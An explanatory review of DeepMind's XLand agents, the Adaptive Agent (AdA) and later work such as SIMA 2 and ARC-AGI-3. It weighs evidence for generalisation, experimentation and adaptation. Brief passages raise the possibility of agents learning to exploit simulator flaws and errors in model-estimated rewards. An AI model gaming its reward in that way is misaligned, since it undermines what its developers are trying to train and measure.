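The paper's headline result is that the final agent gets some reward in every evaluation task that a human could solve. This measure, called participation, is a low bar because a single rewarding step is enough, and a step lasts about an eighth of a second. The 10th percentile is much better evidence. The agent reached at least 82% of the reference score on about nine games in ten, which it could not have done by only occasionally finding a reward by chance.

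The claim about tasks "that a human could solve" holds for the generated test set but not for every solvable task the researchers tried. Stooke and colleagues examined the 5% of test tasks in which the agent never scored and judged them impossible. One had a physics bug, and the rest required getting the co-player to hold something or stand on a certain floor, which it had no reason to do. But the researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, and in one of these the co-player follows the agent, so the agent can lead it to the right floor. The agent never scored in that task until it was given extra training.

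The agent is also told its goal, which makes the problem easier. It doesn't have to discover what earns a reward, and the structure of its network matches the way goals are written. It still has to connect the predicates to what it sees, find the objects and deal with co-players whose goals it doesn't know. This is a substantial skill, but narrower than working out what a new game is about.

The test games were new combinations of the four relations and the objects used in the training games, with the same physics. Hide and seek was not a training game, but agents had often been given the goal of seeing an opponent who was busy with something else, so the seeker's role was already familiar.

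The best evidence for wider generality comes from the hand-written tasks, some of which the training generator could produce only very rarely or not at all. In "Stop Rolling", for example, the agent has to keep a sphere off the bottom floor without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, scoring while it fell. The final agent threw it up a slope and often trapped it against a wall with its body, then collected rewards for the rest of the game. In another experiment, the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through 500 games, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as one that started with the new goal. Its design probably helped, because its memory doesn't depend on the goal.

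These results show that the agents' skills carry over to unusual situations within XLand, but not that the agents could cope with different physics, a different way of specifying goals or a different kind of game. DeepMind described the agents fairly modestly, as "starting to be generally capable within this task space".

### Trial and error, or just trying things?

DeepMind also described the agents as experimenting and using tools. The main example of experimentation is a puzzle in which a black cube and a yellow cube must both be near a purple cube but not near each other, so the purple cube has to go in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them several times. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement and left the cubes alone.

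The agent couldn't see its reward, so stopping at the right moment suggests that it recognises success. The researchers could also tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state, which supports the same conclusion. Neither finding shows that the agent learned from its failed attempts, as a person experimenting would. An agent that shuffled the cubes at random until the result looked right would behave in much the same way. Comparing the number of attempts with that of a random shuffler, or checking whether the agent avoids arrangements that have already failed, would help to separate the two explanations. The task with the following co-player is evidence against learning from failed attempts, because the agent needed to try different ways of influencing its co-player and, according to Stooke and colleagues, did not.

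To test tool use, the researchers put a purple pyramid on a high floor with no ramp, a situation that never arose in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up. Its estimate of future reward rose sharply once the slab was in position, which suggests that it recognised a way up. It is much less clear whether the agent had been trying to build one. Stooke and colleagues suggested that it might instead have been throwing objects to look for a hidden ramp, or that it might disturb its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do.

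DeepMind published videos of the agent reaching the pyramid in several ways, and said that such behaviour often looked accidental but occurred consistently. However, the agent failed when it needed several ramps to climb several floors. It also failed to bridge a chasm, because it fell in and couldn't get out. Training worlds had no inescapable pits, so this failure may reflect a lack of caution more than an inability to build. The evidence supports the claim that the agent can use a ramp its own actions have produced, but not that it plans to make one.

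The claims about cooperation have a similar weakness. In one game, an agent could use either a purple or a yellow sphere, while its co-player needed the yellow one. Later versions of the agent chose the purple sphere more often, even though this didn't generally raise their scores. Stooke and colleagues interpreted this as avoiding conflict. But they ran the game in a single world, where an agent that simply preferred purple would have made the same choice.

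### Thirty minutes of extra training

The agents' skills also gave them a head start on difficult tasks. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent further on individual hand-written tasks, for 100 million steps each, or about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. New agents trained for the same 30 minutes reached 9% and scored nothing on most tasks. The agent also learned to lead its co-player to the right floor through this further training.

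The comparison shows that what the agent learned in XLand was useful for tasks it couldn't yet do well. It doesn't show that the whole process is efficient, because the fine-tuned agent had already been through a training run about two thousand times as long as the 30 minutes each agent spent on the new task. Fine-tuning also changes the network's weights, and each new task needed its own training run.

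### The argument about AGI

The announcement set off a debate on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks. In *DeepMind*, the post that opened the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo called the result a big deal and compared it to GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, which was fairly weak. He expected that two more papers and perhaps a thousand times more computing power would produce the equivalent of GPT-3 for agents that pursue goals. Asked when AGI would arrive, he gave a 50% chance by 2030.

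One critic replied that the laws of physics in XLand never change, that its goal language is very limited, and that the agent often seemed to try vaguely relevant things until something worked. Kokotajlo answered that humans also evolved under one set of physical laws, and offered to bet that larger agents would cope with a richer goal language. He agreed that the agents didn't seem very smart but thought they would improve smoothly with scale. The critic responded that the work should be judged by what was new in the test tasks, and that physics the agent had seen billions of times didn't count. This is a good objection to calling the agents general, but it leaves open how far the method could go with more varied worlds.

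Another participant, who had worked on simpler versions of this kind of training, doubted it could achieve much. They argued that realistic worlds are expensive to build, that agents learn to exploit flaws in simulators, and that an agent starting from nothing needs enormous amounts of experience. They suggested giving the agent prior knowledge, such as by building a pretrained language model into the part that reads the goal.

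### Worlds from a learned model

DeepMind's later work addressed the effort of building worlds and the agents' lack of prior knowledge. XLand's generator could only rearrange tiles and objects that people had designed. A learned world model is a neural network that generates what a player sees in response to the player's actions, so nobody has to program each world's geometry and physics. DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, creates such worlds from text descriptions, and DeepMind has used them to test and train its SIMA agents, which follow instructions in many different 3D games. The current version, SIMA 2, is built on the company's Gemini language model, so it starts with the knowledge Gemini gained in training.

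XLand's software tracks the position of every object, so it can calculate rewards exactly, whereas in a generated world the agent's success has to be judged from the images. For SIMA 2's self-training, DeepMind used Gemini to propose tasks and estimate rewards. This allows a much wider range of goals but also introduces errors that the agent could learn to exploit.

In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who researches AI and games, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play multiple games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode". He was open-minded about using SIMA 2 in robotics, but said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

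## AdA: learning the rules of a new task within minutes

An XLand agent always knew its goal, and the physics of its world never changed. For the next project, DeepMind added rules that differ from task to task and hid some of them from the agent. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) describe the resulting Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA gets several attempts at each task and has to use the early ones to learn how the task works.

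### Rules that turn objects into other objects

The new environment, XLand 2.0, keeps the generated 3D worlds and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects to create. For example, if a rule has the condition "near(yellow sphere, black cube)" and creates a purple cube, the sphere and the black cube disappear when they come within a metre of each other, and the purple cube appears. A task can hide an entire rule, one of its objects, or just the relation that triggers it. In the last case, the player knows that the sphere and the black cube trigger the rule, but not whether they have to touch.

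The goals are simpler than in the original XLand, and most of the difficulty comes from chains of rules. To make a single-player task, an algorithm picks a goal and adds one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence to obtain the objects in the goal. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up something the player needs. Bauer and colleagues put the number of possible tasks above 10^40. Like the original XLand's 10^37 games, these are different combinations, not different skills.

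In the task "Wrong Pair Disappears", the player has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. Of the two hidden rules, one creates the cube and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. The world also has one-way drops and poor visibility, so the player can't look everything over first.

Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, depending on the task. Then the world resets and every object returns, but AdA keeps its memory. In the first trials, AdA tries combinations of objects and comes across either the solution or the dead end. Once it finds the solution, it collects the right objects more directly in later trials. By the eighth trial, it scores nearly as well as a version of AdA with extra training on the test tasks. AdA's weights stay the same throughout, so all the improvement is in-context adaptation.

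### Training a policy that learns

AdA acquired this ability through meta-reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for its performance over a series of trials. In training, AdA played each task for one to six trials, and the system cleared its memory only when a new task began. The quantity to maximise is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{kT-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where k is the number of trials, T is the number of steps in each, and E is the average over tasks as well as over the agent's play. The sum runs across the breaks between trials, so a reward in the fourth trial also reinforces the experiments in the first trial that led to it.

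The test task "Two Doors" shows why this favours memory. The goal object is behind one of two large blocks at opposite ends of the world, and the player has time to reach only one of them. Over six trials, a player without memory finds the object three times on average, while a player that remembers its first trial averages 5.5 because it can miss only once. AdA also receives its previous action and reward as inputs, which lets it connect its actions with their rewards, whereas the original XLand agents never received their reward as an input.

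On the project's website, Bauer and colleagues show four "Same Signature" tasks that look identical at the start. They have the same world, objects and number of hidden rules, but the rules differ. No fixed plan can solve all four, so an agent has to find out which task it is in.

### Three ingredients and a teacher

Bauer and colleagues attribute AdA's adaptation to a large and varied pool of tasks, an attention-based memory, and an automatic curriculum. The full pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games into 25 billion tasks. The memory is a Transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, and it can directly retrieve stored moments from earlier trials.

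The curriculum keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which AdA seems to have the most left to learn. Ideally, it would measure regret, the gap between AdA's score and the best possible score, but nobody knows the best possible score. It therefore uses the error in the network's own estimates of future reward:

$$\left| r_t + \gamma \hat{v}_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t \right|$$

Here v̂ is the estimated future reward. If the network estimates 10, then receives a reward of 1 and raises its estimate to 20, the error with γ = 0.9 is |1 + 18 − 10| = 9. Large errors suggest that AdA hasn't mastered the task. The curriculum counts only errors in the last trial, because errors in earlier trials may just come from exploring. New tasks replace archived ones that have smaller errors.

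Large networks also needed a teacher. For its first four billion steps, AdA learned partly by distillation from a smaller agent that had trained from scratch. Unlike the earlier projects, AdA did not use population-based training. Bauer and colleagues tested each component by replacing it:

| Component | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer memory | Plain recurrent network | Failed to adapt |
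| Transformer memory | Recurrent network with attention | Kept most of the performance |
| Curriculum | Tasks drawn at random | Much lower scores |
| Curriculum | A filter like XLand's | Lower scores, mainly with many trials |
| 25 billion tasks | 200 million tasks | Lower scores, mainly on the weakest tasks |
| Teacher, for the largest network | Training from scratch | Worse than a network about a tenth of the size |

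The second row suggests that attention matters more than the Transformer architecture itself. Most of these comparisons used only one training run per version, so the evidence is limited, although five repeated runs of a smaller AdA gave similar scores.

Distillation also helped when the teacher and student were the same size, even when the comparison counted the teacher's experience. Bauer and colleagues suspect that an agent forms poor internal representations early in training, which a fresh student can avoid.

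### What scaling bought

The researchers tested Transformers with 6 million to 265 million parameters. After the same number of training steps, larger models scored higher, especially on the tasks where agents did worst and when agents had more trials. This resembles the scaling laws of language models, whose performance improves predictably with size.

But each step takes more computation in a larger network. When Bauer and colleagues gave every network the same total amount of computation, the best had about 57 million parameters. That amount was enough for 23 billion steps at that size but only 5 billion for the largest network, which used 4 billion of them to learn from the teacher. The researchers also suspected that their software used more computation than necessary to run large networks during play. When they counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger networks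 still did better, though by a smaller margin. The results support using larger networks when experience is limited, but not always when computation is limited.

Extending the agent's memory from 600 to 4,200 steps was a more reliable way to raise scores, and some of the benefit remained when the amount of computation was the same. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. Agents trained on up to 24 trials, with four times the memory, could keep improving for more than half an hour.

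The size of the task pool mattered more for larger networks, which seem to overfit more easily to a small pool. The variety of the tasks also mattered, since networks above 42 million parameters did worse when every task took place in an empty room, while larger networks kept doing better when the terrain varied. The agents trained on the two pools had different teachers, so terrain may not explain the whole difference.

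### A thousand unseen tasks

The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters in total and trained for 100 billion steps. Bauer and colleagues tested it on 1,000 generated tasks whose combinations of goal and rules had not appeared in training. On over 80% of these tasks, its final-trial score rose when it was given more trials. An agent without memory would do no better in its eighth trial than in its first, so this is strong evidence that AdA learns during the test. Its ability to adapt did not lower its single-trial performance, which matched that of an agent trained only for single trials.

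The paper describes AdA's behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration", which is harder to establish. AdA might simply be trying combinations until one earns a reward, then repeating it more quickly. A player planning its experiments might give up some reward in the first of eight trials to learn more for the other seven. AdA is told how many trials remain, but its first-trial scores were the same whether it had one trial or eight. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that AdA's approach may be the best one for these tasks, or that training may have discouraged it from giving up early reward.

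In one navigation task, AdA had to turn right to reach a yellow cube. According to the website, it tended to explore only the left path for several trials and earned no reward. A player testing hypotheses should have tried the other path after the first failure.

### The comparison with people

To compare AdA with humans, the researchers wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first completed 23 practice tasks. Since a person's memory can't be reset, each player did each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

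People and AdA both improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few trials. But the human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The score defined as 100% was also AdA's own, reached after extra training on these tasks. To correct for such differences, Bauer and colleagues also divided each group's scores by that group's own maximum. This gives a fairer comparison of how quickly they improved, but doesn't show which group played better.

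AdA did not train on the hand-written tasks, but the researchers used its scores on them to choose the training settings. They report little tuning, so the effect may be small. The 1,000 generated tasks are still a cleaner test of adaptation, but they have no human results for comparison.

People and AdA performed very differently on some tasks. In "Spacer Tool", the player must bring two objects together without touching or lifting either, since doing so destroys them. The solution is to push them with a third object. People could do this, but AdA couldn't, even after extra training. Bauer and colleagues note that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. AdA did better than people at the version of "Small Workstation" with all the rules visible, where the player must combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off. People probably failed because of the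 controls.

The "human timescale" describes how quickly AdA adapts after training. AdA acts 7.5 times a second, so its 100 billion training steps amount to more than 400 years of continuous play, on top of about 100 years for its teacher. Training took five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised AI chips. The 23 practice tasks given to people understate their preparation, because they also bring years of experience with objects and spaces, though none of that came from XLand, where AdA got all of its experience.

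### Partners and demonstrations

Bauer and colleagues trained a separate agent half on single-player tasks and half on cooperative tasks, where both players share a goal. Its training partners were earlier versions of itself and a player that acted at random. In the task "Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly", an opaque wall separates the players, who must pass three objects across in a particular order. Two copies of the agent got better at this with more trials. They were rewarded only for the shared goal, so the division of labour between them was emergent.

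The broader evidence for teamwork is weaker. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of AdA did much better than AdA with a partner acting at random. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as division of labour, but two competent players searching independently would also find objects faster, and a random partner can get in the way. The tests also paired AdA with its own copies, not with people or unfamiliar agents.

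AdA could also learn from a demonstration. An expert agent controlled AdA's body for the first trial while AdA received the usual observations, and then AdA took over. This raised its median score, though not to the expert's level. AdA could usually reproduce solutions that involved one or two rules, but tended to remember only part of longer ones. After one human demonstration of the yellow cube task, it reliably took the right-hand path, but a human demonstration of "Spacer Tool" made no difference. Demonstrations seem to help AdA choose among things it can already do, without giving it new skills.

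### A foundation model for reinforcement learning?

Bauer and colleagues presented AdA as a step towards an "RL foundation model", an agent that trains on a vast range of tasks and can then adapt to many others after a few attempts. Within XLand 2.0, AdA meets much of that description. But all its test tasks used the same few shapes, colours and relations as its training tasks, and the researchers didn't test it in another environment. Language models came to be called foundation models because they were useful for work that their developers had not specifically prepared them for.

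Researchers have since kept trying to build agents that learn new tasks through memory alone. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on hundreds of tasks from several domains and report clear gains on held-out tasks. They also say that an earlier method, which trains a network on records of other agents' learning, had generalised poorly to unseen tasks even at larger scale. Building agents that can adapt beyond a single simulated world was thus still a research problem three years after AdA.

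Robotics researchers have also used reinforcement learning at a later stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) starts with a policy that already succeeds at some of its tasks and improves it through practice, whereas AdA had to learn its basic abilities through reinforcement learning. The paper treats generalisation to arbitrary tasks as unrealistic and requires the training and test tasks to be related.

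### Is open-endedness essential?

Four members of the AdA team later helped write *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a superhuman AI must be able to keep producing things that are both novel and learnable to a human observer. Its outputs are novel if the observer can't fully predict what comes next, and learnable if studying earlier outputs helps the observer predict later ones. Television static doesn't meet both conditions because it is unpredictable but has no pattern to learn, and neither does a clock, which is easy to learn but soon stops producing anything new.

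Hughes and colleagues think the ingredients for such a system already exist, and propose building it on foundation models. Unlike AdA, the system would begin with knowledge from human data. They also treat safety as part of the problem, because a system that keeps inventing things is hard to test in advance for everything it might do.

The argument captures what people would expect from a superhuman intelligence, since an AI that could only repeat what humans know would hardly count as one. But the argument is less persuasive as a guide to training. A system could make important discoveries after an ordinary, finite training run, and an endless supply of new tasks could still teach only variations on the same skills.

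### Unfamiliar games for language models

Language models have since become good at a problem much like AdA's. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

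This is partly harder than AdA's test, because AdA always received its goal and its tasks shared one world, though the player here has unlimited time to think and doesn't have to control a body in 3D. AdA's inputs and controls don't fit these games, so the results don't provide a direct ranking of the two methods.

People can solve all the games. When the test launched in March 2026, frontier AI scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026). By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapted setup, a version with more reasoning effort needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, but only with the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026*.

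The setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its internal reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large gain from these settings with an earlier model. In AdA's experiments, the agent's ability to adapt had also depended heavily on what it could remember. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, considers it fair to use general settings available to all users, but not setups made specifically for the test.

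GPT-6 Astra's notes also make its adaptation easier to inspect. It recorded positions, rules and plans in its own compact notation, while AdA's memory consists of network activity that people can't read directly. The notes are better evidence of an explicit model of the game than AdA's movements are, although they may not contain everything that drives GPT-6 Astra's choices.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that AI developers can generate millions of tasks resembling a test, and the test's creators believe this happened, deliberately or not, with the two previous ARC tests. They kept some of the new games private to make such training harder. If companies did train their models on large collections of invented games, they would have been applying AdA's method to a language model.

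In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI either. It points out that its games have fixed rules and goals, and is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.
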